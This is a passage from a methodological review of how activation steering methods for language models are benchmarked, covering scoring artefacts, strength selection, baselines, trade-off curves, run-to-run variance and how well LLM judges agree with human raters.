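A method therefore gains four times as much from expressing the concept faintly as from then expressing it fully, which makes the added sentence even more attractive. This also makes the results depend heavily on how the judge separates a 0 from a 1. Krishna and colleagues' joint score has a similar problem, because its style classifier gives only a yes-or-no label.

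Very different methods can have the same average score. A method that scores 1.2 on three quarters of its responses and 0 on the rest averages 0.9, as does one that scores a perfect 2 on 45% and 0 on the rest. A user might prefer either, depending on whether failed answers are easy to spot and regenerate. Reporting the share of responses that score 0 would distinguish the two methods.

### Choosing the strength on the scored data

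A method's score can also rise without any change in its outputs if the researcher picks the steering strength that scores best and reports the score from the same responses. Some strengths will score well by luck, and picking the highest score favors those strengths.

A rough calculation gives the size of the error. For Jin and colleagues' method, scores for the same concept varied across instructions with a standard deviation of about 0.43, so an average over ten instructions would have a standard error of about 0.43 / √10 = 0.14. If a researcher tries 14 equally good strengths, and the errors in their averages are independent, the highest average will be about 1.7 standard errors, or about 0.23, above the true value.

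An inflation of 0.23 would be almost as large as the difference-of-means vector's average score on AxBench. The actual inflation would probably be smaller, because scores at neighboring strengths tend to rise and fall together. AxBench avoids this inflation by splitting its instructions. A study with too few instructions to split could use one strength for every concept, as Jin and colleagues do, as long as it fixes that strength before looking at the test scores.

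### Baselines a steering study should report

Krishna and colleagues found the flaw in the geometric mean by scoring a system they knew to be useless. Steering researchers could do the same with a few baselines that use no steering. The list below is an inference from the style transfer cases.

| Baseline | What a good score for it would mean |
|---|---|
| The unsteered model's answer | The concept appears anyway, or the judge is too generous |
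| A text on the concept, written for another instruction | The instruct score is too easy to satisfy |
| A random mixture of these two | The study averages the scores before combining them |
| The existing text on the concept that best fits the instruction | A loose match with the instruction is enough |
| The unsteered answer plus one sentence on the concept | The judge rewards a mere mention |

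These take little work. A researcher could reuse the responses in AxBench's training data for the second, third and fourth rows. Only the last row needs new text, at one sentence per concept.

Prompting also belongs beside them, even though a prompted model does attempt the task, because it is the easiest alternative to steering. Anyone who can use a model can prompt it, while steering requires access to the model's activations. A study that compares steering methods only with one another can show which is best, but not whether any of them is worth using over a prompt.

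On AxBench, prompting's lead over the original steering methods was uneven. Wu and colleagues' online leaderboard gives the scores for each model and layer:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, the best steering method in the 2025 paper | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
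| HyperSteer | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – |

On the smaller model, steering at layer 10 came close to prompting. Prompting worked much better on the larger model, probably because a larger model follows instructions better. ReFT-r1 gained little from the larger model at one layer and did worse at the other.

The prompting row also helps readers judge results that don't mention prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen's sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA, for example, but Jin and colleagues list LoRA at 0.641 and 0.602 for layer 20 of the two models. A method that matches LoRA is therefore still behind prompting, and far behind on the larger model.

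HyperSteer, which uses a second network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, scores slightly higher than prompting in both settings where it has a score. The leaderboard's averages make the lead look larger, at 0.917 to 0.894, because prompting's average includes two settings where HyperSteer has no score. Prompting averages 0.903 on the two settings they share. For concepts that HyperSteer hadn't seen in training, Jin and colleagues list it at 0.608 and 0.934, well below prompting on both models.

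Jin and colleagues report a lead over prompting on unseen concepts of 0.253 on the smaller model and 0.022 on the larger one. They estimate that a sample of 100 concepts, the number they used, gives an average within 0.038 of the average for their full set of 500. The lead on the smaller model is therefore far too large to come from the choice of concepts, but the lead on the larger model is within that margin and deserves less trust.

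They also took the prompting scores from earlier papers instead of running the baseline on their own sample, and AxBench hasn't published its list of unseen concepts. The two scores probably come from different concepts, so the difference of 0.022 could easily disappear if both methods were tested on the same ones. Their method was tested under harder conditions in one respect, because it used a single strength throughout.

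Prompting is also not always simple. AxBench uses GPT-4o-mini to write a separate prompt for each concept, and Jin and colleagues point out that this adds a cost and a dependence on a more capable model. A study should print its prompts, because a steering method can beat a badly written prompt without being good.

In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) use prompting to train a steering method. They compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt, and found that the prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. Their method learns from the activations how strongly to steer at each token, and it compares favorably with prompting on AxBench.

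For training, they can keep only the prompted responses that score well with two judges, one for the target attribute and one for coherence. They suggest that this filter may let the method outperform the prompting it imitates. The filter works somewhat like the internal classifier that Tikhonov and colleagues used to select sentences. If a study used the same judge to filter the training data and score the results, some of the improvement could come from fitting whatever that judge tends to score highly, so a second judge from another developer would be a useful check.

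## At what strength should methods be compared, and how stable are the results?

A steering method's target score and the damage it does to the text both depend on the steering strength. If a study tests one method at low strength and another at high strength, the difference in their scores may come from the settings rather than the methods. Style transfer systems have similar settings, and style transfer researchers encountered this problem first.

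### Trade-off curves

A trade-off curve plots a method's target score against an unwanted side effect, such as lost content or fluency, with one point for each setting. Mir and colleagues drew such curves in 2019 for the three systems they tested on Yelp reviews. They tried five weights on the part of the training that separates style from content for Shen and colleagues' system, and three for the adversarially regularized autoencoder. The delete-and-retrieve system has a threshold for how many style words it may remove, so they could test four values without retraining.

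In all three systems, content preservation and naturalness fell as the style changed more. Across all their settings, the autoencoder and the delete-and-retrieve system performed about equally well, and both kept more naturalness than Shen and colleagues' system. Comparing only the autoencoder's weakest setting with the delete-and-retrieve system's strongest would have made the two look very different.

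One method is better than another if its curve is higher, meaning it keeps more content for the same change in style. Moving along a curve changes only the method's setting. The evidence from 2019 is thin because each curve has only three to five points, and some of them might have been different if the researchers had retrained the systems.

### How much retraining changes a score

Tikhonov and colleagues measured this in the same year. They trained four related sentiment systems and another group's published system from scratch five times each. The runs differed only in the randomness of training and sampling, yet accuracy varied by up to 5 percentage points and BLEU between source and output by up to 8 points.

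The error margins of several systems overlapped, so their order in a table of single results could have been luck. The trade-off between accuracy and BLEU also appeared among runs of the same system. A research group that published only its most accurate run might therefore seem to have improved the system when that run had only gained accuracy at the expense of BLEU. Tikhonov and colleagues ask for error margins over several retrainings, and for improvements that are clear in both scores.

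The gap between the highest and lowest of five runs averages about 2.3 standard deviations, so a gap of 5 points suggests a standard deviation of roughly 2.1 points. If two systems with this much variation are each trained once, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence that one is better. Averaging five runs of each system reduces that standard deviation to about 1.4 points. The 5-point gap is the largest in the paper, so the noise would usually be smaller.

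The lesson applies directly to steering methods that are trained gradually from a random start. It needs adapting for the difference of means, which always gives the same vector for the same examples. For that method, chance variation comes from which examples the researcher happens to use.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how much steering vectors depend on the sample of examples used to compute them, for 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. For each behavior, Braun drew 25 random subsets of each size tested and compared their vectors with the vector from all 500 pairs of examples. For most behaviors, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

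These figures are inflated because the subsets are part of the 500 pairs used to compute the full vector. If the pairs vary independently, a cosine of 0.95 with the full vector implies a cosine of about 0.86 between vectors from two separate sets of 150. Many studies use fewer than 150 examples, and AxBench has 72 of each kind per concept.

### Equal numbers are not equal pushes

Comparing steering methods at the same α is unfair, because a method whose vectors are twice as long needs only half the α to shift the activations by the same amount.

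Useful steering strengths can differ greatly between methods and between models. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models with difference-of-means vectors and vectors from a probe, a linear classifier trained to distinguish activations with and without the concept. On two of the models, the probe's vectors needed about 20 times the strength of the difference-of-means vectors to have a similar effect. On the third, the probe's useful strengths were more than 20 times smaller than on the other two.

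One solution is to compare methods at equal text quality. Heyman and Vandeputte choose a level of coherence and search for the strength that produces it. They start with a range from 0 to 10 and test the middle. If the answers are more coherent than the chosen level, they search the upper half, and otherwise the lower half. They then estimate the target score at that level from the nearest results above and below it. The search assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises. A plot of coherence against strength would show whether this holds.

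*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) sets the fixed-strength methods to the same average concept score, then compares whole curves for each dataset. One method, which controls the angle of the activations at every token, greatly increased perplexity at high strengths.

Comparing methods at a single matched level can mislead when their curves cross. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the new method reached higher concept ratings on AxBench than any other method did at any level of fluency. But an older method, Linear-AcT, had higher ratings over a narrow range where the text was most fluent. A user who can't accept any loss of fluency might prefer the older method.

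Even full curves can mislead if they average over many targets. The same paper steers models toward seven emotions, and one of its methods uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the activations vary most. The averaged curve for PCA is well below the curve for the difference of means, yet PCA scores higher in the results table. The table uses the best strength for each emotion, and that strength varies more across emotions for PCA. The made-up scores below show how this can happen.

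| Strength | Method A, joy | Method A, fear | Method A, average | Method B, joy | Method B, fear | Method B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 80 | 45 |

Method A has the higher average at any single strength applied to all emotions, but Method B leads 80 to 60 when the strength is chosen separately for each emotion. Method B is therefore the better choice unless one strength has to be used for every emotion.

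### A broad comparison without curves

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* covers more kinds of method than most studies. It compares prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three steering methods on four models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. The main task was to include one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or swimming, in the response to a short request like "Tell a story". The study generated 1,000 responses for each combination of model, method and concept.

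On the base models, steering that raised the concept score also lowered fluency and made the responses less relevant to the request. One steered model kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." Of the three steering methods, the difference of means best balanced these qualities, but prompting and fine-tuning beat all three. When the task was to remove toxicity, however, every steering method did better than both prompting and fine-tuning.

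On the instruction-trained versions, steering barely raised the concept score, and fluency stayed close to the maximum. The paper concludes that instruction training makes models resistant to steering. However, weak steering also produces fluent text with hardly any sign of the concept, and the paper reports an average for each method instead of showing how scores change with steering strength. The same doubt applies to its finding that steering works less well on larger models. The paper itself recommends trying a range of settings for two of its steering methods.

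Fan and colleagues tried a range of steering strengths, and two of their three models were instruction-trained versions of Gemma and Llama. Both could be steered at some strengths, though not reliably. Plotting results against steering strength for the base and instruction-trained versions of one model would show whether the instruction-trained version needs stronger steering or breaks down before the concept appears.

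### Too weak, successful or too strong

In late 2025, *What Can We Actually Steer?* noted that earlier work on choosing the steering strength had not systematically covered diverse behaviors. Fan and colleagues have since produced about 1.4 million steered responses from 150 concepts, 50 prompts, three models and two kinds of vector, using 45 strengths for difference-of-means vectors and 18 for probe vectors.

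An LLM judge labeled each response as understeered, successful or oversteered. For example, if a model is steered to use emojis and asked what machine learning is, an ordinary definition is understeered, a definition with an emoji or two is successful, and a string of emojis with no definition is oversteered. Fan and colleagues excluded cases where the unsteered model already showed the target concept.

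As strength rose, understeered responses became steadily less common and oversteered ones more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. The table gives the percentage of successes across all strengths.

| Model and vector | All concepts | Wording and format | Manner of answering | Persona, topic and framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, difference of means | 18.7 | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
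| Qwen3 1.7B, probe | 10.7 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, difference of means | 22.2 | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, probe | 23.2 | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, difference of means | 16.1 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, probe | 18.4 | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

These percentages are lower than a well-chosen strength would give, because they include strengths that are plainly too low or too high. A concept that works well only in a narrow range will score poorly. We also can't tell from the table which kind of vector is better, because each kind was tested at its own set of strengths.

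The useful range of strengths varied widely between concepts and less between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the text from unaffected to broken, while for others the text changed gradually.

A study that looks only at the two ends of the range could miss such a peak. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* counts a trait as steerable if its score is below 70 out of 100 without steering and at least 10 points higher at a strength of 2.5, with a rising trend in at least one layer. A trait whose score peaks at a strength of 1.5 and collapses by 2.5 might fail that test.

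Fan and colleagues also found that the outcome is partly predictable after a few tokens. Their method works as follows:

1. The steered model writes the first six tokens of its response.
2. The unsteered model reads the same tokens, so any difference in activations comes from the steering.
3. At several tokens and layers, the researchers measure how far the activations have moved and how closely the movement follows the steering vector.
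4. A set of decision trees uses these measurements, along with the strength and the vector's length, to predict one of the three labels.

For difference-of-means vectors, the average F1 score over the three labels was about 0.8 on concepts in the trees' training data and about 0.7 on new ones. The predictor correctly classified 87% to 93% of the oversteered responses. It did worst on successes, misclassifying 20% to 37% of them as understeered. Most of the useful information came from the first two tokens.

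This reduces the amount of text needed to search for a good strength. Fan and colleagues ranked the strengths for each prompt by predicted success and tried up to 20 of them. Their search found a working strength about 98% as often as trying every strength in full, with about 11% of the generated text. But a prompt counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so the success rate isn't comparable with that of a method that gets one attempt at a fixed strength.

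### When an average hides failures

A steering vector can raise the average target score while lowering it on many individual prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied this with multiple-choice questions on 40 behaviors and two models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. At seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured m(α), the logit of the answer that matches the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits the seven values. For these strengths, it works out as

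s = (1/7) Σ α × m(α)

where 7 is the sum of the squared strengths. A positive slope means that stronger steering favors the matching answer, and a negative one means that it does the opposite.

The slope for a whole dataset is the average of the slopes for its questions. Suppose 60 out of 100 questions have a slope of 2 and the other 40 have a slope of −1. The average is 0.8, the same as if all 100 had a slope of 0.8, but in the first case steering has the opposite of its intended effect on 40% of the questions. For several behaviors in the study, that share was close to half.

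Some of the variation between questions came from the answer letter rather than the behavior. Tan and colleagues made the answer matching the behavior (A) in half of the examples and (B) in the other half, so that the vector wouldn't simply encode a letter. Steering still worked better for one letter than for the other, and the favored letter differed between behaviors. The letter preference explained much of the variation in some datasets and hardly any in others.

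Braun later found that steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, although the average effect was positive. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors. These counts include shifts too small to change the model's answer. A share of roughly 50% is also what one would expect from a vector unrelated to the behavior, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the vector does harm.

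Braun then built vectors from seven kinds of training prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or five worked examples. The vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, but no kind of prompt was clearly better on average. The vectors often differed in their effects on individual questions, and for some pairs these effects were negatively correlated. A researcher who changed the training prompts could therefore get nearly the same average while different questions went wrong.

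Before testing the vector, a researcher can also check whether the activation differences from the individual pairs of examples point in similar directions. In the thesis, steering had larger effects and moved fewer questions the wrong way when the directions were similar. When the differences are scattered, no single direction represents the behavior well.

Both studies used older models and multiple-choice questions, so the exact shares may not apply to open answers from newer models. Fan and colleagues' labels can't provide the shares for those answers, because "understeered" covers both responses that show no change and responses that change in the wrong direction.

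### Moving a vector to a new task

Researchers usually build a vector from one kind of prompt and then use it on others. Tan and colleagues tested how well this works by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Behaviors that were easy to steer in one setting tended to be easy to steer in the other, although the effects were smaller on average. The rank correlation across behaviors between steerability with and without the added instructions was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen.

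Vectors also transferred somewhat less well when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings. The correlations were weak (−0.26 and −0.46), but they suggest a practical limit, since people often want to steer a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* tests whether steering vectors transfer to writing tasks, using Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The 36 traits are preferences such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or rhyme. The vectors came from answers to everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The models then had to write 125 summaries and 100 emails in the requested styles.

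On the everyday questions, the ten most steerable traits in both models included bullet points, step-by-step structure, capitals for emphasis, rhetorical questions, formal tone and informal tone. The ten least steerable included rhyme, screenplays, tweets and the third person. Steering worked very well for emojis only in Qwen, and for words that imitate sounds only in Llama.

This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' result that format is the hardest kind of concept to steer. But the writing study uses the best strength for each trait, while Fan and colleagues' percentages cover the whole range of strengths. Fan and colleagues' formats also include strict demands, such as exactly three bullet points. The conflict may therefore be due more to how the studies measured steering than to how the models behave.

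Many traits weakened in the summaries and emails, more often in the summaries. Second-person narrative and header-based structure transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger in both. Some of this change may come from the scoring, because one judge scored the everyday answers from 0 to 100 and a different judge scored the writing tasks from −2 to 2. The same judge would have to score both to isolate the effect of the new task.

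The way the study chose its strengths could also have inflated the original scores. For each trait, the researchers tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then smaller steps around the best one. They kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100. They judged each setting on answers to only five questions, so some of the chosen settings probably scored highest by chance.

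The study also combined up to four vectors, since a user may want an email to be informal, sarcastic and full of exaggeration. It tested adding the vectors after removing their overlap, applying them at different layers, and averaging them in two ways. With every method, the traits became significantly weaker as the number of vectors grew, and the best balance between trait strength and coherence required new tuning for each setting.

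Geometry explains some of the difficulty of combining trait vectors. Averaging four vectors applies each at a quarter of its strength. Adding them keeps each at full strength, but if they are equally long and at right angles, the sum moves the activations twice as far as a single vector does. A strength that was safe for each trait alone may therefore be too high for the combination.

### What a fair comparison reports

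The following procedure is an inference from these studies:

1. Divide the prompts into one part for building the vector, one for choosing the strength and layer, and one for the final test. Tan and colleagues used 40%, 10% and 50%, and chose the layer on the middle part.
2. Run every method from a strength with no visible effect to one that breaks the text. Plot the target score against each cost, and put the unsteered model and a prompted model on the same plot.
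3. Give every method the same freedom to tune, whether that is one strength for everything, one per target or one per prompt.
4. Repeat the work with new random seeds for learned methods and new draws of examples for the difference of means. Try more than one wording of the training prompts.
5. Report the spread over test prompts and the share of prompts on which steering lowered the target score. Include at least one task that played no part in building the vector.

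The number of responses stays manageable if the repetitions cover only the chosen strength. With 100 concepts, 20 test prompts and 10 strengths, a curve takes 20,000 responses for each method and model. Testing four more draws of training examples at the chosen strength adds 8,000. The total of 28,000 is about 8% of the 337,500 responses that Fan and colleagues collected for each model with the difference of means.

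Using the same test prompts for every method usually also makes the comparison more precise, because a prompt that is hard for one method is often hard for another, though Braun's negative correlations show that this isn't always true. The safest way to get the error margin is to compute the difference between two methods on each prompt and measure how much those differences vary.

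## How well do automatic scores agree with people?

Even a careful comparison of methods depends on scores that measure what they should, and researchers usually check these scores against people's ratings. In 2021, Briakou and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on formality transfer. Where a paper used both human and automatic evaluation, the system people rated best also had the best automatic score in 60% of cases.

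The entries in their table come to 35 cases, with most of the disagreements in style and fluency:

| Aspect | Same best system | Different best system |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 4 | 7 |
| Content | 10 | 1 |
| Fluency | 2 | 4 |
| Overall quality | 5 | 2 |

Most of the papers in the content row used BLEU. BLEU is unreliable for judging individual rewrites, yet the system with the best BLEU score differed from the one people rated best only once. A score can apparently identify the best method even when it is unreliable on single texts, at least if the methods differ a lot.

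When automatic and human rankings differ, researchers usually trust the human one. This is reasonable for formality, which depends on how readers perceive a text, but only if the readers agree with one another.

### How consistent are the raters?

More than 70% of style transfer papers use human ratings. In a separate review of human evaluation, Briakou and colleagues found that papers often say too little about how they collected these ratings. Protocols vary a great deal, so the missing detail makes results hard to compare. In Briakou and colleagues' 2021 formality study, raters scored content on a six-step scale from "completely dissimilar" to "completely equivalent", scored fluency on a five-step scale, and ranked the outputs by overall quality. In 2022, Lai and colleagues had people rate style, content and fluency from 0 to 100.

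The form of the question also affects how well raters agree. When Mir and colleagues had people compare two texts and choose the more natural one, Fleiss' kappa was 0.526. When people scored each text separately, it was 0.312 at best. Raters who compare texts don't have to decide what a 3 out of 5 means. But comparison brought no such gain in agreement about style.

Lai and colleagues collected human ratings more carefully than most researchers do. They recruited eight highly proficient English speakers, gave them detailed guidelines with sample ratings, and collected two ratings of every output. Agreement was lowest for style, the property the systems were supposed to change, at 0.52, compared with 0.66 for fluency and 0.86 for content.

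Adding raters helps, because their individual errors partly cancel out. If the scores of two raters correlate at r and their errors are independent, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The reliability of an average over k raters is its expected correlation with the average of another k raters. If the correlation r between two individual raters is 0.5, a reliability of 0.8 requires four raters. If r is 0.15, it requires 23.

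### LLM judges in style transfer

*Multidimensional Evaluation for Text Style Transfer Using ChatGPT* (Lai, Toral and Nissim, 2023) used the 2022 ratings to test an early LLM judge. For each source sentence, ChatGPT scored all nine rewrites, including the human one, from 0 to 100 on one aspect at a time and explained each score.

Agreement was measured in several ways, including the share of pairs of systems that the judge and the people put in the same order, and Kendall's tau over all the outputs. Tau is the share of output pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so a tau of 0.5 means that about three pairs in four agree.

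| Aspect | System pairs, two people | System pairs, ChatGPT and people | Tau, two people | Tau, ChatGPT and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 97.2% | 87.5% | 0.495 | 0.543 |
| Style, toward formal | 88.9% | 86.1% | 0.440 | 0.472 |
| Style, toward informal | 72.2% | 66.7% | 0.019 | 0.166 |
| Fluency | 91.7% | 83.3% | 0.390 | 0.425 |

The third row shows that people barely agreed about informality. Their tau of 0.019 means they put only about 51% of pairs in the same order, when chance alone would give 50%. This was not visible in the 2022 figure of 0.52 for style because that figure covered both directions. No automatic score can agree well with ratings that contain so little shared judgment, so ChatGPT's 0.166 reflects the quality of the ratings as much as the quality of the judge.

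ChatGPT's tau is higher than the human tau in every row, but this doesn't show that it rates better than a person. Its scores were probably compared with the average of the two raters' scores, which is less noisy than either rater's scores alone. The human tau measures how well the two raters agree with each other.

Many of the pairs in the system rankings were easy to order, so those results are less impressive than they look beside the tau values. In the 2022 content ratings, three systems scored far below the other five and the human rewrites. Half of the 36 pairs match one of those three with one of the other six. If ChatGPT ordered all of these easy pairs correctly, its 87.5% means it got about 75% of the remaining pairs right. On the same assumption, the learned metric BLEURT, at 94.4%, got about 89% of them right.

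ChatGPT was also inconsistent. When two systems produced the same sentence, "That way you can still go by your last name," it gave one copy 90 for content because of a missing comma and the other 100. It refused to score another rewrite, "Not all guys break up with their girl," because it flagged a word as offensive. Such refusals are probably rarer with newer models. Any study can test for inconsistency by including a few duplicates.

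Lai and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that asked for all three aspects at once. It lowered tau for every aspect (for content, from 0.543 to 0.487), but for fluency it raised the share of system pairs ranked in the right order from 83.3% to 91.7%. The better prompt therefore depends on whether a study needs to judge single outputs or rank systems.

Ostheimer and colleagues continued this work in 2024, and Mukherjee and colleagues extended it in 2025 to newer models, more tasks, and Hindi and Bengali. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings for two LLM judges, a style classifier and the cosine similarity of embeddings.

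| Task | Style, GPT-4 | Style, Llama 3.1 8B | Style, classifier | Content, GPT-4 | Content, cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Sentiment, Hindi | 0.87 | −0.11 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Sentiment, Bengali | 0.82 | −0.17 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Detoxification, English | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Detoxification, Hindi | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

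GPT-4 agrees with people about style far more than the classifier does in all five tasks. The small Llama model is nearly useless with a graded scale, but its correlation with human ratings for English sentiment rises from 0.16 to 0.49 when it only has to answer yes or no. Measuring style by degree is better in principle, but it requires a judge that can use the scale.

The results for content are less clear. Plain cosine similarity beats GPT-4 on English sentiment and Hindi detoxification. With Spearman's correlation, GPT-4 does better on English sentiment (0.36 to 0.27) but is still slightly behind on Hindi detoxification. Most of the outputs came from language models such as GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which may rarely lose the content of a short sentence. If so, a metric has little variation to predict, and its correlation will be low even if it makes few mistakes.

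A single correlation also can't show whether GPT-4 scores outputs from GPT-3.5, which has the same developer, too high. To find out, a researcher would have to compare GPT-4's scoring errors across systems.

### Human checks in steering papers

Steering researchers adopted LLM judges once they were established, and many check the judges' scores against human judgments. These checks differ so much that their results are hard to compare.

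Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) steered a model to write like a chatbot user rather than an assistant (*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*). Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) steered the sentiment, topic and formality of text from diffusion language models (*Steering Without Breaking*). Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce both text and images, testing whether a vector built from one also steers the other (*Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*).

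| Study | Raters | Material | Agreement between people | Agreement of judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Five people | 30 outputs each | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Jeong and colleagues, brevity | 30 paid participants, six per text | 200 requests | 0.800 (Kendall's W) | 0.798 (Spearman) |
| Jeong and colleagues, informality | The same | The same | 0.432 (Kendall's W) | 0.439 (Spearman) |
| Zhou and colleagues, sentiment | Two of the authors | 100 texts with the judge's labels | 98% | 99% |
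| Zhou and colleagues, fluency | The same | The same | 66% | 73% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Three reviews per pair | 320 pairs of texts or images | Not given | 0.62 (Cohen's kappa) |
| *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* | One annotator | Answers to sort into three classes | Not possible | 94% |

If the figures in the AxBench row are correlations, the judge's 0.58 is a moderate result, even though it is about the same as a person's 0.57. Assuming independent errors, as before, a judge that made no errors would correlate with a single rater at √0.57, or about 0.75.

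The matching numbers for Jeong and colleagues are misleading in a similar way. Agreement among the six raters is 0.432 and the judge's correlation with their average is 0.439, but the first is Kendall's W and the second is Spearman's correlation. A W of 0.432 among six raters corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.32 between pairs of raters. The average of all six is much more reliable, at about 0.74 by the formula above, so a perfect judge could correlate with it at about 0.86. People's disagreement about informality explains only part of the gap between 0.86 and the judge's 0.439.

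### Where the judge and the people differed

Jeong and colleagues also give the averages for each steering strength, which are more useful than the correlations. Their judge, GPT-5 Mini, scored short requests such as "best headphones for flights?" from 1 to 5 on three qualities, including information pacing, which is how much a message holds back details instead of giving them all at once.

| Quality | People, unsteered | People, strength 0.3 | Judge, unsteered | Judge, strength 0.3 |
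|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 2.29 | 4.15 | 1.80 | 4.18 |
| Informality | 2.18 | 3.32 | 1.02 | 1.50 |
| Information pacing | 2.23 | 3.83 | 2.08 | 4.50 |

People's scores and the judge's scores both rose with steering for all three qualities, but by different amounts. For informality, people's scores rose by 1.14 points and the judge's by only 0.48. The judge's scores rose about 30% more than people's for brevity and about 50% more for information pacing. If one steering vector mainly shortened the requests and another mainly made them more casual, this judge would score the first higher, even if people thought the two worked equally well.

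This is not visible in the overall correlation of 0.800. That figure also combines requests from four steering strengths, so part of it comes from the large differences between strengths. A judge could achieve that part just by noticing how strongly the model was steered. Correlations within each strength would be a harder test.

It is also unclear how typical the rated requests were. In the paper's main experiment, with the same model, layer and strength, the judge's average score for informality was 3.66, compared with 1.50 for the rated requests. The two experiments used different sets of requests, and the judge's scoring may have varied between runs, so the human ratings may not apply to the main result for informality.

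Zhou and colleagues also had trouble with formality. Their raters agreed with 89% of the judge's formality labels overall, and with 99% of the "formal" ones, but with only 55% of the "informal" ones. Along with the near-random human ratings that Lai and colleagues analyzed in 2023, this makes informality a poor target for a study with only a few raters. Informal writing may cover more features, such as slang, missing capitals, short sentences and a chatty tone, and raters may weigh them differently.

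### Raters who know the judge's answer

Zhou and colleagues checked the labels that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had given to 100 texts. Two of them looked at the labels and marked whether they agreed, so their ratings were not independent of the judge's. They then discussed the 47 texts on which the two had differed about at least one label and settled on a joint verdict.

This procedure probably raises agreement, because someone who would have given a text a 4 for fluency may accept a 3 as close enough, whereas independent raters would have recorded the difference. The authors also knew what result they hoped to find, and they may have understood the rubric differently from outside readers.

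The high percentages can also say little about difficult texts. For sentiment, the two authors gave the same verdict on 98% of the labels, but Cohen's kappa was −0.01. The formula shows why:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each author rejected a different one of 100 sentiment labels, they would agree on 98. Two people who each reject 1% of labels at random would agree 98.02% of the time, so κ = (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01. Zhou and colleagues reasonably point out that the percentage is more informative here. But the low kappa also shows that the sample had almost no doubtful cases on which to test the authors' judgment.

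Raters accepted at least 78% of the lowest and highest fluency scores, but only 55% of the 3s. Zhou and colleagues argue that this matters little because they use the fluency score mainly to exclude very bad text. For one of their models, though, they also use it to compare methods, because perplexity was unreliable. On that model, their three main methods averaged 2.56, 2.64 and 2.97 out of 5 for fluency when steering one attribute. Those averages may include many scores from the middle of the scale, where the judge is least reliable.

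Zeng and colleagues avoided most of these problems. Their reviewers saw a steered and an unsteered output side by side, in random order, without knowing which was which. The question was also chosen at random. For emotion, it was either which output was happier or which was sadder, so the steered output was the right answer only about half of the time. A reviewer or judge that just picked the odder text would gain nothing. The reviewers could also answer that neither output clearly showed more of the attribute.

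The resulting kappa of 0.62 is lower than Zhou and colleagues' percentages, but it comes from a much stricter test. However, half of the 320 pairs were images, so the figure doesn't describe text alone. The judge's prompt also included example pairs on which the reviewers had agreed, with their answers. These examples probably helped the judge call ties the way these particular reviewers do, and a judge without them might agree with the reviewers less. A choice between two outputs shows only that an attribute increased, not by how much.

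A single annotator, as in the last row of the table, can't show whether another person would have answered differently.

### Judging outputs and ranking methods

Most of these checks measure whether a judge scores individual outputs as people do. Steering studies are usually run to find out which method is better, and a judge can score outputs well but rank methods badly, or the reverse.

Suppose people's scores on a scale from 0 to 2 have a standard deviation of 0.7, and a judge's scores equal theirs plus random errors with the same standard deviation. The correlation between the judge's scores and people's is then only about 0.71. But averaging over 200 outputs reduces the error to about 0.7 / √200 = 0.05, so the judge could reliably tell apart two methods whose average scores differ by 0.2.

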